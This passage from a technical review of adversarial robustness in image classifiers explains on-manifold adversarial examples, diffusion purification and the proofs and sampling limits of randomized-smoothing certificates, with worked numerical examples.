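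Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. For real datasets, they trained a generative model for each class, encoded an image as a short list of numbers, and changed those numbers until the classifier mislabelled the regenerated image. They found such examples, but with much more difficulty than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes recognisably altered the image's content, for example by removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

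Some of these images are only approximately on the manifold because the generative models were imperfect, and most of the images of faces did not look very realistic. The FONTS results don't have this problem. There, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the ordinary test error as the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors found by a search. Ordinary attacks, by contrast, succeeded about as often however low the test error was. More training data and projection therefore complement each other, since each addresses errors that the other leaves.

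However, a low test error may not be enough. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem often called Adversarial Spheres. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on another 20 million.

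They then searched for errors with a gradient attack that kept the point on its sphere by rescaling it to its original distance from the centre after each step. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a starting point on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. So although no errors appeared in 20 million random tests, a typical data point was much closer to an error than to another data point.

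Gilmer and colleagues prove that something like this has to happen on the sphere. If a classifier has an error rate of μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For a fixed error rate the distance is O(1/√n), meaning that it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. With an error rate of 1% and n = 500, it is at most about 0.10. Doubling that limit would require an error rate below two in a million. The bound holds for every classifier, because it comes from a fact about spheres: among all regions with a given share of the surface, a round cap stays furthest from the other points, and in high dimensions even a small cap reaches almost to the equator.

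The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors, which has no adversarial examples on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues obtained one by training a simpler network on unlimited data. When they trained the same network on only a million points, it had errors along most of its 500 axes, although 20 million random tests again found none.

How far the result applies to images depends on the dimension of their manifold. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so nearly all directions stay on it. If a class of images formed a 30-dimensional sphere of radius 1, then at an error rate of 1% the average distance to the nearest error could be up to about 0.42. Gilmer and colleagues' attack also found no errors in tests with fewer than 100 dimensions. On-manifold attacks are probably a smaller problem for images than the 500-dimensional experiment suggests, but this relies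 on a rough estimate of the manifold's dimension.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a result for images with any number of pixel values between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, where a class spread evenly over all possible images has U = 1. If the classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of all possible images, then a random member of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with probability at least

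1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For U = 1 and ε = 1.74, the longest change that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows, this covers all but about one image in two billion. But real classes are far more concentrated. If a class used only the middle 99% of each pixel's range, its density in 3,072 dimensions would already be about 2.6 × 10¹³, and the formula would give a negative number, which guarantees nothing. For data exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, U is infinite, and Shafahi and colleagues exclude that case. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. Their theorem doesn't rule out a successful projection defence for natural images.

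### Random noise and chosen perturbations

A flat boundary explains most of the difference between random and chosen changes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider an image x with a flat decision boundary nearby, so that everything beyond the boundary is an error. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image by a typical amount σ in the direction of the boundary, whatever it does in other directions. If a share μ of the noisy copies end up beyond the boundary, the distance to it must be

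d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary is about 0.23 away. The noise is much longer, because every dimension adds to its length. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, its typical length is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. An attacker who heads straight for the boundary can therefore cross it with a change less than a twentieth as long as the noise, even though the noise crosses it only 1% of the time.

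Real decision boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. A network with adversarial training deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

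The formula predicts the distance to the nearest error of any kind less accurately. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 made the network classify it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, that error rate would place it 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189. An attack that could produce any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

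Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how much larger random changes need to be than adversarial ones to change a classifier's label. For three datasets they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, and for ImageNet they used two published networks with 1,000 classes. They attacked each image and recorded the L2 length of the smallest successful attack they found. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that length, and counted the image as misclassified if any of them changed the label.

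| Test images | Clean accuracy | Vulnerable to attack | Random, up to 2 times as long | Random, up to 5 times | Random, up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST pairs | 99.4% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic sign pairs | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
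| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.52% | 97.07% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

The last three columns give shares of the vulnerable images, and the figures for pairs are medians. The test is strict because even one wrong answer in 2,000 counts. Even so, random changes five times as long as a successful attack left the label unchanged for about 87% to 97% of vulnerable images in the three smaller datasets.

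Random changes ten times as long as the adversarial ones caused more errors than they would if the decision boundary were flat. On CIFAR-10, a flat boundary would be √3072 / 10, or about 5.5, standard deviations away, so 2,000 random changes would almost never cross it. Yet at least one caused an error for four images in ten. The boundaries may curve towards those images, or the attacks may have missed the nearest errors. The difference in distance could still be modest, because a boundary 3.3 standard deviations away would produce about one error in 2,000 attempts.

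Sutton and colleagues conclude that defences based on added noise are inefficient in high dimensions, because the number of samples needed to find a single error grows exponentially with the dimension. This is true when the total length of the noise is a fixed multiple of the attack's length, since the noise in each direction then shrinks as dimensions are added. Their argument doesn't rule out the voting defence, which fixes σ, the amount of noise in each direction. With σ = 0.25 and a flat boundary 0.5 away, about 2.3% of noisy copies cross the boundary in any number of dimensions.

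### Whether noise can repair an attacked image

The vote adds noise to an image that an attacker may already have changed. If the boundary is flat, this does not correct the label, because more than half of the noisy copies stay on the same side of the boundary as the image. Suppose the boundary is 0.23 from the clean image and the attack moves the image by 0.5, so that it lies 0.27 beyond the boundary. With σ = 0.25, about 86% of the noisy copies are also on the wrong side, and the vote returns the attacker's label.

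Noise alone can reverse an attack only where the region of misclassified images is small or strongly curved. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* gives evidence that these regions are usually broad. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it gradually rotated a perturbation of fixed length from a random direction to the direction of a successful attack. Accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of that path. A nearly flat boundary would produce such a sharp drop. The study infers that a little Gaussian noise rarely moves an image out of an adversarial region.

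When noise is added first, the purifier can help by moving the boundary away from the clean image. It lowers the base classifier's error rate on noisy copies, and in Ford and colleagues' formula a lower error rate means a more distant boundary. If purification reduces the error rate at σ = 0.25 from 40% to 10%, the distance from the clean image to a flat boundary grows from 0.06 to 0.32. An attack of length 0.2 that changed the majority label without the purifier would then no longer change it.

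Ford and colleagues also show that the error rate limits how far noisy copies can typically be from the nearest error, whatever the shape of the boundary. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly. The five networks they tested were already close to it, so moving errors much further from the noisy copies would require making fewer mistakes on those copies.

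Studies disagree about whether training with noise achieves this. Ford and colleagues found that it increased both the noise a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Kindermans and Staats found that it removed most adversarial errors on their curves, but they had 66 million correctly labelled images. Sutton and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it greatly reduced accuracy, with no significant gain against attacks. The disagreement matters most for the purify-first order, which needs a classifier that tolerates noise.

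### What projection removes and what it leaves

Near a clean image the manifold is roughly flat, so an attack δ splits into two parts at right angles:

δ = δ_on + δ_off

Here δ_on runs along the manifold and δ_off leads away from it. An exact projection removes δ_off and leaves δ_on. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, δ_on was close to zero, so projection recovered the original image. But those attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the projection gains nothing from δ_off and can use the whole perturbation budget on δ_on.

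Where the manifold curves, the projected image can be further from the clean image than the attacked image was. The attack moves the image by at most ε. The clean image is on the manifold, so projecting the attacked image to the nearest manifold point moves it by at most another ε. The projected image may therefore be up to 2ε from the clean image.

At best, projection leaves only the classifier's errors on ordinary-looking images near the original. That would be a very good result for Kindermans and Staats's curves, with an accuracy of about 95%, but a poor one for the 500-dimensional spheres, where almost every point has such an error nearby. A learned purifier also only approximates the projection, and an attacker may be able to make it return an image that is not on the true manifold.

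### What diffusion purifiers do to an image

Diffusion purifiers move attacked images further from the clean originals, so they do not behave like an exact projection. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* attacked CIFAR-10 images at the usual budget of 8/255 and found that purification increased their average L2 distance to the clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. Variants with fewer random steps increased it to 3.08 and 2.81. Structural similarity, a score meant to reflect how alike two images look to a person, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew with other attacks, with random perturbations and on ImageNet, so the usual explanation that purification brings an image closer to the clean one is wrong for these models.

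The longer distance does little harm because most of it is random. Purification moves clean images too, and the classifier still labels about 86% of them correctly. In effect, the purifier shrinks the attacker's small perturbation and adds a large random one that the classifier mostly tolerates.

To separate the two effects, the study purified many slightly different versions of the same image. Before purification, the versions lay about 1.00 from their common centre. Afterwards, they lay 3.28 from their centre when each run used fresh random numbers, but only 0.24 when every run used the same ones. For a given set of random numbers, the purifier thus moves all the versions to nearly the same place, although that place isn't the clean image.

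The study calls this effect compression. The compression rate is the distance between a purified perturbed image and the purified clean image, divided by the length of the perturbation, so a lower rate means that less of the perturbation remains. For attacks that used the same random numbers as the test, the rate predicted robust accuracy fairly well:

| Purifier | Average compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
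|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise, then removes it in random steps | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Removes noise without adding any first | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Uses deterministic removal steps | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions combine the compression rate with measurements of how large a perturbation the classifier tolerates on purified clean images. Purifying more heavily lowers the rate. For the purifier in the first row, increasing the timesteps from 10 to 150 reduced the rate from 0.552 to 0.201 and raised robust accuracy from 0.1% to 35.3%.

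The same purifier's robust accuracy at 100 timesteps rose from 23.7% to 71.9% when the attacker could not predict the random numbers. The study attributes the increase to attacks that point in the wrong direction. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* had reported a much smaller loss from reusing the same noise, so the effect's size evidently depends on the test.

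Compression is also uneven. The study works this out for data that follow a bell curve with variance s² in a given direction. Each purification step of size h multiplies a displacement in that direction by

1 − h / s²

Variance is large along the manifold and small across it. With h = 0.01, a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of the displacement at each step, and a direction with variance 0.02 keeps 50%. After ten steps, about 90% of the first displacement remains, but only 0.1% of the second. Measurements on a diffusion model showed the same trend, with compression that was strong at first and weakened as the remaining perturbation turned towards the manifold. In this respect diffusion purifiers resemble a projection, and they preserve the part of an attack that an attacker who knows about them would use.

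## Proofs for the vote: the certified radius

The geometry of the data manifold gives reasons to expect purification to help, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The proof of the vote's guarantee relies only on how often the base classifier gives its most frequent label when random noise changes the input.

### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result. Let f be the base classifier and g the smoothed classifier, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives label A to the noisy copies of an input x with probability p_A, and gives no other label with probability above p_B. Then g returns A for every input closer to x than the L2 distance

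R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Take σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9. The other labels share the remaining 10%, so p_B is at most 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, which gives R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If no wrong label gets more than 5%, R rises to 0.73. A defender who knows only p_A can always use 1 − p_A for p_B, and the formula becomes

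R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

which is positive only if p_A is above one half.

Extra noise lowers p_A, so doubling σ to 1.0 in the example increases the radius only if p_A stays above about 74%.

Earlier proofs covered the same procedure but gave smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues credit Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) with the first proof, which used inequalities from research on data privacy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, improved on it by measuring how far an attack can shift the distribution of labels. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, their formula gives a radius of about 0.52.

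### Why the worst base classifier is a half-space

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels and one fixed attack δ. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of the attacked image form a cloud of the same shape centred on x + δ. The defender knows that f gives label A to at least a share p_A of the first cloud. The proof finds the smallest share of the second cloud that f could then label A.

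Suppose an opponent can design f freely, as long as A gets a share p_A of the first cloud. To make A's share of the second cloud as small as possible, the opponent gives label A to points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. Specifically, the opponent ranks every point z by its density in the second cloud divided by its density in the first, and gives label A to the lowest-ranked points until they make up a share p_A of the first cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two distributions apart from a sample, this is the best strategy.

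For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, that ratio is

exp( δ · (z − x) / σ² − ‖δ‖² / 2σ² )

It depends on z only through how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The worst possible f therefore gives label A to everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, a region called a half-space. For A to get a share p_A of the first cloud, the boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The second cloud is centred closer to the boundary, or beyond it, so A's share falls to

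Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖ / σ )

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, an attack of length 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the copies and one of length 0.5 leaves it with at least 61%. At 0.64 the guaranteed share reaches 50%, and an attack of length 0.8 could reduce it to 38%.

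With more than two labels, the opponent also places a half-space for the runner-up on the far side of x. The attack can raise the runner-up's share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting this bound equal to A's guaranteed share gives the full formula for R, including the factor of one half.

This flat boundary is as far from x as the one in Ford and colleagues' formula for an error rate of 1 − p_A. They used it to approximate the distance to the nearest error, whereas in the proof it is the worst case. The guarantee covers only the majority label, so the base classifier may still make errors at distances from x much smaller than R.

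### Any purifier that acts after the noise

The theorem covers "any deterministic or random function" f. In the noise-first order, the purifier and classifier together are such a function, so the certificate needs no assumptions about the purifier. It holds even if the purifier adds false details or moves images further from the manifold. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property, meaning that the certificate depends on the base classifier only through the probability of its leading label. Knowing the weights of the purifier and classifier doesn't help an attacker, because the proof covers the worst possible f.

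The proof compares the effect of one function f on two clouds of noisy copies, one around x and one around x + δ, so f must take a noisy copy as its only input. If the purifier also used the original input, for instance to keep its output within a set distance of that input, f would be a different function for x and for x + δ, and the comparison would fail. A diffusion purifier may use its own random numbers if it draws new ones for every copy. The noise level σ must also be the same for all inputs.

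The attacker may know the whole design and every weight, but must also choose δ without knowing the random draws for the next vote. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who knows all the draws in advance, who could compute the vote's result for any perturbation and search for one that changes it.

The purifier's quality still determines the radius. If the purifier raises p_A from 0.6 to 0.9 at σ = 0.5, R increases from 0.13 to 0.64. The purifier also avoids the need for a classifier trained on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that this need usually prevents defenders from certifying off-the-shelf models directly.

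The proof allows an arbitrarily complicated purifier, but it needs simple noise. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify classifiers against tampering with their training data, using several kinds of randomness at once. This makes the ratio between the two distributions too complicated for a Neyman–Pearson proof, so they use looser measures of the difference. Adding the noise first avoids this problem because only simple Gaussian noise comes before the purifier, and any later randomness counts as part of f.

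### How tight the radius is

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula can't be improved without more information about f. For any attack longer than R, some base classifier has the same p_A and p_B but lets the attack change the majority label. The half-space from the proof is an example. For a two-label classifier with a flat boundary, R is exactly the distance to that boundary.

Other classifiers can be far more robust than their certificates indicate. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each input is a single number. Suppose σ = 1 and the base classifier returns one label between −0.61 and 0.61 and another label everywhere else. At x = 0, about 54% of the noisy copies get the outer label, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But the inner label's share of the vote is largest at x = 0 and shrinks in both directions, so no perturbation can change the majority.

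Real networks fall somewhere between these cases. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 on images that it labelled correctly and could certify. The attack succeeded on 17% of them with a budget of 1.5 times the certified radius, and on 53% with twice the radius. A stronger attack might have succeeded more often, so the remaining 47% aren't necessarily robust at that distance.

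### What more copies can and can't do

The smoothed classifier in the theorem uses exact probabilities, while a real defence takes a vote over n copies. Let q be the chance that one copy gets the wrong label. On average nq copies are wrong, and the vote can fail only if at least n/2 are, which is n(1/2 − q) more than the average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent draws strays from its expected value, limits the chance of this. For q below one half,

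probability of a wrong vote ≤ exp( −2n(1/2 − q)² )

With q = 0.4, the bound is 13.5% for 100 copies and about two in a billion for 1,000. The bound is cautious, since the actual chance that at least half of 100 copies are wrong is about 2.7%.

Voting amplifies the lead of whichever label is ahead, even if that label is wrong. Suppose that an attack has raised q to 0.6 and there are only two labels. A single copy would get the correct label 40% of the time, but by the same formula, a vote over 1,000 copies would be right at most about twice in a billion attempts.

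Both values of q can occur in the earlier example. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 on the clean image, an attack of length 0.51 can raise q to 0.4, and one of length 0.77 can raise it to 0.6. Against the worst-case half-space, a vote over 1,000 copies would almost always be right in the first case and almost always wrong in the second. The noise is independent from copy to copy, so more copies reduce sampling error. They can't correct an attack that has changed the majority, because every copy contains the same perturbation. In the purify-first order, all the copies also come from the same purified image, so the vote can't correct the purifier's mistakes.

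With more than two labels, the correct one can win with 40% of the votes if the wrong votes are spread out. This may not help much in practice. Cohen and colleagues observed that most of the votes the leading label doesn't get usually go to a single runner-up. An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label.

A close vote also needs many more copies. To keep the bound below 0.1%, the defender needs 346 copies when q is 0.4, about 34,500 when it is 0.49, and about 3.5 million when it is 0.499.

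### Estimating the radius from a sample

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label. They then draw 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label. Using the same copies for both steps would bias the estimate, because a label can lead partly by luck.

The share of votes might be higher than the true p_A, so the defender replaces it with a lower confidence bound. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the lowest value of p_A that would still produce at least as many votes with probability α. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001. If the leading label gets 90% of the votes and σ is 0.5, the bound and the resulting radius depend on the number of copies as follows:

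| Votes for the leading label | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 |
| 90,000 of 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |

The exact value for p_A = 0.9 is 0.64, so going far beyond 100,000 copies would gain almost nothing here.

Sampling matters more when the votes are nearly unanimous. Even if all n copies get the same label, the defender can conclude only that p_A is at least α^(1/n), which limits the radius to

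R = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With α = 0.001, the largest possible radii are:

| Copies, all with the same label | Limit in units of σ | Limit at σ = 0.25 | Limit at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 2.17 |

The limit grows very slowly with the number of copies. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4σ needs roughly 100,000 copies, though their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would need about 24 million. The limit is why certified accuracy in their plots drops suddenly to zero at a certain radius. The only other way to certify larger radii is to raise σ. At 100,000 copies per image, 50,000 ImageNet images take more than 1,500 hours of GPU time, according to *RRISE* (2026).

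Most certificates use 1 − p_A as the bound on the runner-up, which is loose when the other votes are spread over many labels. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) emphasises that the full formula can certify a radius even when p_A is below one half. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.15, the full formula gives R = 0.23, while the simplified formula gives no certificate. To use the full formula, the defender needs reliable bounds on both probabilities. Li and colleagues estimate both and divide the permitted chance of error between the two estimates.

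A defence that averages confidences can also have a certificate. Cohen and colleagues cite a more general theorem, which other researchers published after their paper first appeared. For any function with values between 0 and 1, let h(x) be its average over the noisy copies of x. Then Φ⁻¹(h(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Applying this to the average confidence for one label gives the same formula, with the average in place of p_A.

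The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply to averaged confidences, because they aren't yes-or-no counts. Hoeffding's inequality does, but it gives a looser bound when the average is near 1. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, it subtracts about 0.006 from the average, so the certified radius is at most 2.5σ even if the classifier is completely confident on every copy, compared with 3.8σ for a unanimous vote.

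### Abstaining

A defender who needs only a label, not a radius, can use fewer copies and the coin-toss test described earlier. With probability at least 1 − α, this procedure either returns the smoothed classifier's true answer or abstains. Cohen and colleagues found that, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of clean ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, so they reduced accuracy only slightly.

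An attacker can cause more abstentions without leaving the certified radius. In the example with R = 0.64, an attack of length 0.6 can reduce A's share to about 53%. The smoothed classifier's answer is still A, but a vote over 100 copies would almost never have a large enough majority to return it. With two labels, the defender would need about 2,600 copies for an even chance of getting an answer. For some uses, refusing to answer is as harmful as a wrong label. For such cases, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A stays ahead by a chosen margin.

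### Correctness and certainty

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within the radius, even if that label is wrong. If the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of an elephant image as "cup", the theorem certifies "cup" at the same radius of 0.64. Researchers measuring certified accuracy can check the label against the true one, which a defender in practice doesn't have.

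The defender also doesn't know whether the input has been attacked. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the clean original lies within the radius and has the same label, so the attack didn't change the answer. But an attacker with a larger budget may have moved the image well into another class's region, where the wrong label has a large certified radius. A large radius is therefore reassuring only if the defender knows the attacker's budget.

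Because of sampling, each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being false at α = 0.001, so up to ten in 10,000 could be false on average. Cohen and colleagues give a correction for this in test scores. If the procedure reports a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images, the correction gives 99.9% confidence that the smoothed classifier is correct and robust on at least 48% of them.

Some other methods give certificates without this chance of error. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build networks whose output can't change faster than a known rate K. With two labels, the distance to the nearest change of label is then at least the size of the output divided by K. Multiplying the rates of all the layers, the usual way to bound K for ordinary networks, often gives a huge number and a tiny radius. Hu and colleagues avoid this by designing and training the whole network for the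 purpose. A defender who wants to keep an existing classifier and purifier can't do that, and has to accept the small chance of error from sampling.

### From L2 to L-infinity

The theorem covers L2 changes, but many attack experiments use L-infinity budgets. An L-infinity budget of ε allows an L2 change of up to √d · ε, where d is the number of pixel values, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L-infinity radius of R/√d.

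On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 becomes 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. ImageNet images at the usual size of 224 × 224 have 150,528 values, so the same radius becomes about 0.3/255. Both are well below the standard budgets of 8/255 and 4/255.

Since 8-bit files store brightness in steps of 1/255, an L-infinity budget of 0.3/255 doesn't allow an attacker to change a stored image. The original L2 certificate is still useful against attacks on part of an image. A radius of 0.5 covers one-step changes to about 16,000 pixel values, or 11% of the values in an ImageNet picture.

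To cover those budgets, the certified L2 radius would have to be 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 6.09 for ImageNet. With p_A = 0.9, σ would have to be 1.36 for CIFAR-10 and 4.75 for ImageNet, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, σ would have to be at least 0.46 for CIFAR-10 and 1.6 for ImageNet.

Converting to the L1 norm, which sums the sizes of all the changes, is easier because the L2 length of a change is never greater than its L1 length. An L2 radius of 0.64 therefore also covers L1 changes up to 0.64. Li and colleagues prove a separate L1 radius for Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. For two labels and a standard deviation of 0.5, their formula gives 0.57 at p_A = 0.9 and 1.38 at p_A = 0.99. The Gaussian radii are 0.64 and 1.16, so Laplace noise gives a larger radius only when the vote is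 very one-sided.

No conversion helps with rotations, shifts or changes in lighting. These can greatly change a large share of the pixel values without changing the image's content, so they usually fall outside any L2 radius the vote can certify.

### Limits in high dimensions

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that, against L-infinity attacks, other noise drawn independently for each pixel value can't do much better than Gaussian noise. Its example is an attack that raises every value by ε against a base classifier that uses only the sum of the d values. The attack shifts the sum by dε, while independent noise typically shifts it by only σ√d, so the ε needed to overcome the noise shrinks as d grows. The total noise in the sum also approaches a bell curve whatever the distribution of the individual draws,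 so changing that distribution makes little difference.

For p_A of at least one half, their upper limit on the L-infinity radius is

(σ / (2√2 · √d)) · ( 1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B )

For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit on the certified L-infinity radius is about 5.1/255. Gaussian noise gives 2.9/255, so the best independent noise with the same standard deviation could improve on it by a factor of less than two. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation is much worse, because its certified radius stays below 0.15/255 however one-sided the vote is.

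Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extend the argument to noise that is related across pixels. Certifying a fixed L-infinity radius for every possible base classifier requires noise whose variance in almost every pixel value grows in proportion to d. They conclude that the L-infinity radius obtained by dividing the L2 radius by √d is close to the best that smoothing can certify.

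Their result establishes how fast the noise must grow, but its constants are too small to rule out useful noise at common image sizes. To guarantee robustness at 4/255 on ImageNet whenever the leading label is more than 80 percentage points ahead, Blum and colleagues' bound requires noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.12. Kumar and colleagues' formula, which applies only to independent noise, requires about 2.7 for a similar lead. Noise with carefully chosen relationships between pixels might therefore still do better than independent noise on real images.

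Papers differ on how the dimension d affects L2 certificates. Kumar and colleagues write that the L2 radius doesn't suffer from high dimension, since the formula for R doesn't contain d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states that the upper bound on the L2 radius shrinks as 1/√d. Both can be right, depending on what stays fixed. At a given σ and p_A, R is the same in any number of dimensions. But if the total length of the noise is fixed, σ must shrink as 1/√d, and R shrinks with it.

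Xia and colleagues propose splitting the image into two smaller ones and smoothing each separately. Their bound shrinks as 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the sizes of the two parts. If the constants are the same, the bound improves by a factor of about 2.8 when the image is split in half, but still shrinks as 1/√d.

Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image produces a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can tolerate four times the σ and remain as easy to recognise. Its L2 radius is then four times as large, but its L-infinity radius stays the same because √d is also four times as large. This works only if the base classifier can make use of the averaging and the label doesn't depend on fine detail that the noise destroys.

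Measuring more than one probability can also give a larger radius. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the Neyman–Pearson radius as the largest certifiable from the prediction probabilities under a single noise distribution. Its method also measures how often the base classifier is right under a second distribution, which rules out some worst-case classifiers. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), this can certify an L2 radius that grows in proportion to √d, which would cancel the loss from converting to L-infinity.

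## Proofs that rely on the purifier

When purification comes before the vote, the vote's certificate covers changes to the purified input P(x), but the attacker changes x. If R is the certified radius around P(x), the answer is safe as long as the purified version of the attacked input, P(x + δ), stays within R of P(x). The smoothing theorem does not limit the distance between P(x) and P(x + δ).

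Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) state the missing condition in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. When a learned function chooses the centre of the noise, a certificate for the original input also needs "a verified bound" on how far a change to the input can move that centre. Several published theorems bound a similar quantity, but most describe an ideal purifier, and few give a number that a defender could calculate for a particular image.

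### Bounds from the triangle inequality

The bounds below are short derivations from simple properties of the purifier P, not published theorems about diffusion models. They assume that P is deterministic, which a random purifier satisfies only if it uses the same random numbers for every input. When the diffusion purifiers measured earlier drew fresh random numbers each time, their outputs for nearly identical CIFAR-10 images lay about 3.3 from their common centre, which is further than the vote can usually certify.

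Suppose first that the purifier's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. L is a Lipschitz constant of P. Then

‖P(x + δ) − P(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

and this is below R whenever ‖δ‖ is below R/L.

An exact projection may have no such constant. But if the clean image x lies in the set, then P(x) = x, and the projection of the attacked input is at most 2‖δ‖ from x, as shown earlier. A radius R at x therefore protects against every attack with ‖δ‖ < R/2.

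The defender receives x + δ, not x, and measures the radius at P(x + δ). By the same argument, if the attack is shorter than half the measured radius, the clean image lies inside the radius and has the same label.

The factor of 2 can't be improved for sets in general. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius r and an attack of length r moves a clean point to the centre. Every point on the circle is then equally close to the attacked point, and the projection may return the one opposite the clean point, 2r away from it. An attack much shorter than r moves the projected point by little more than the attack's own length, so R/2 is pessimistic for a set that curves gently and has no other part nearby.

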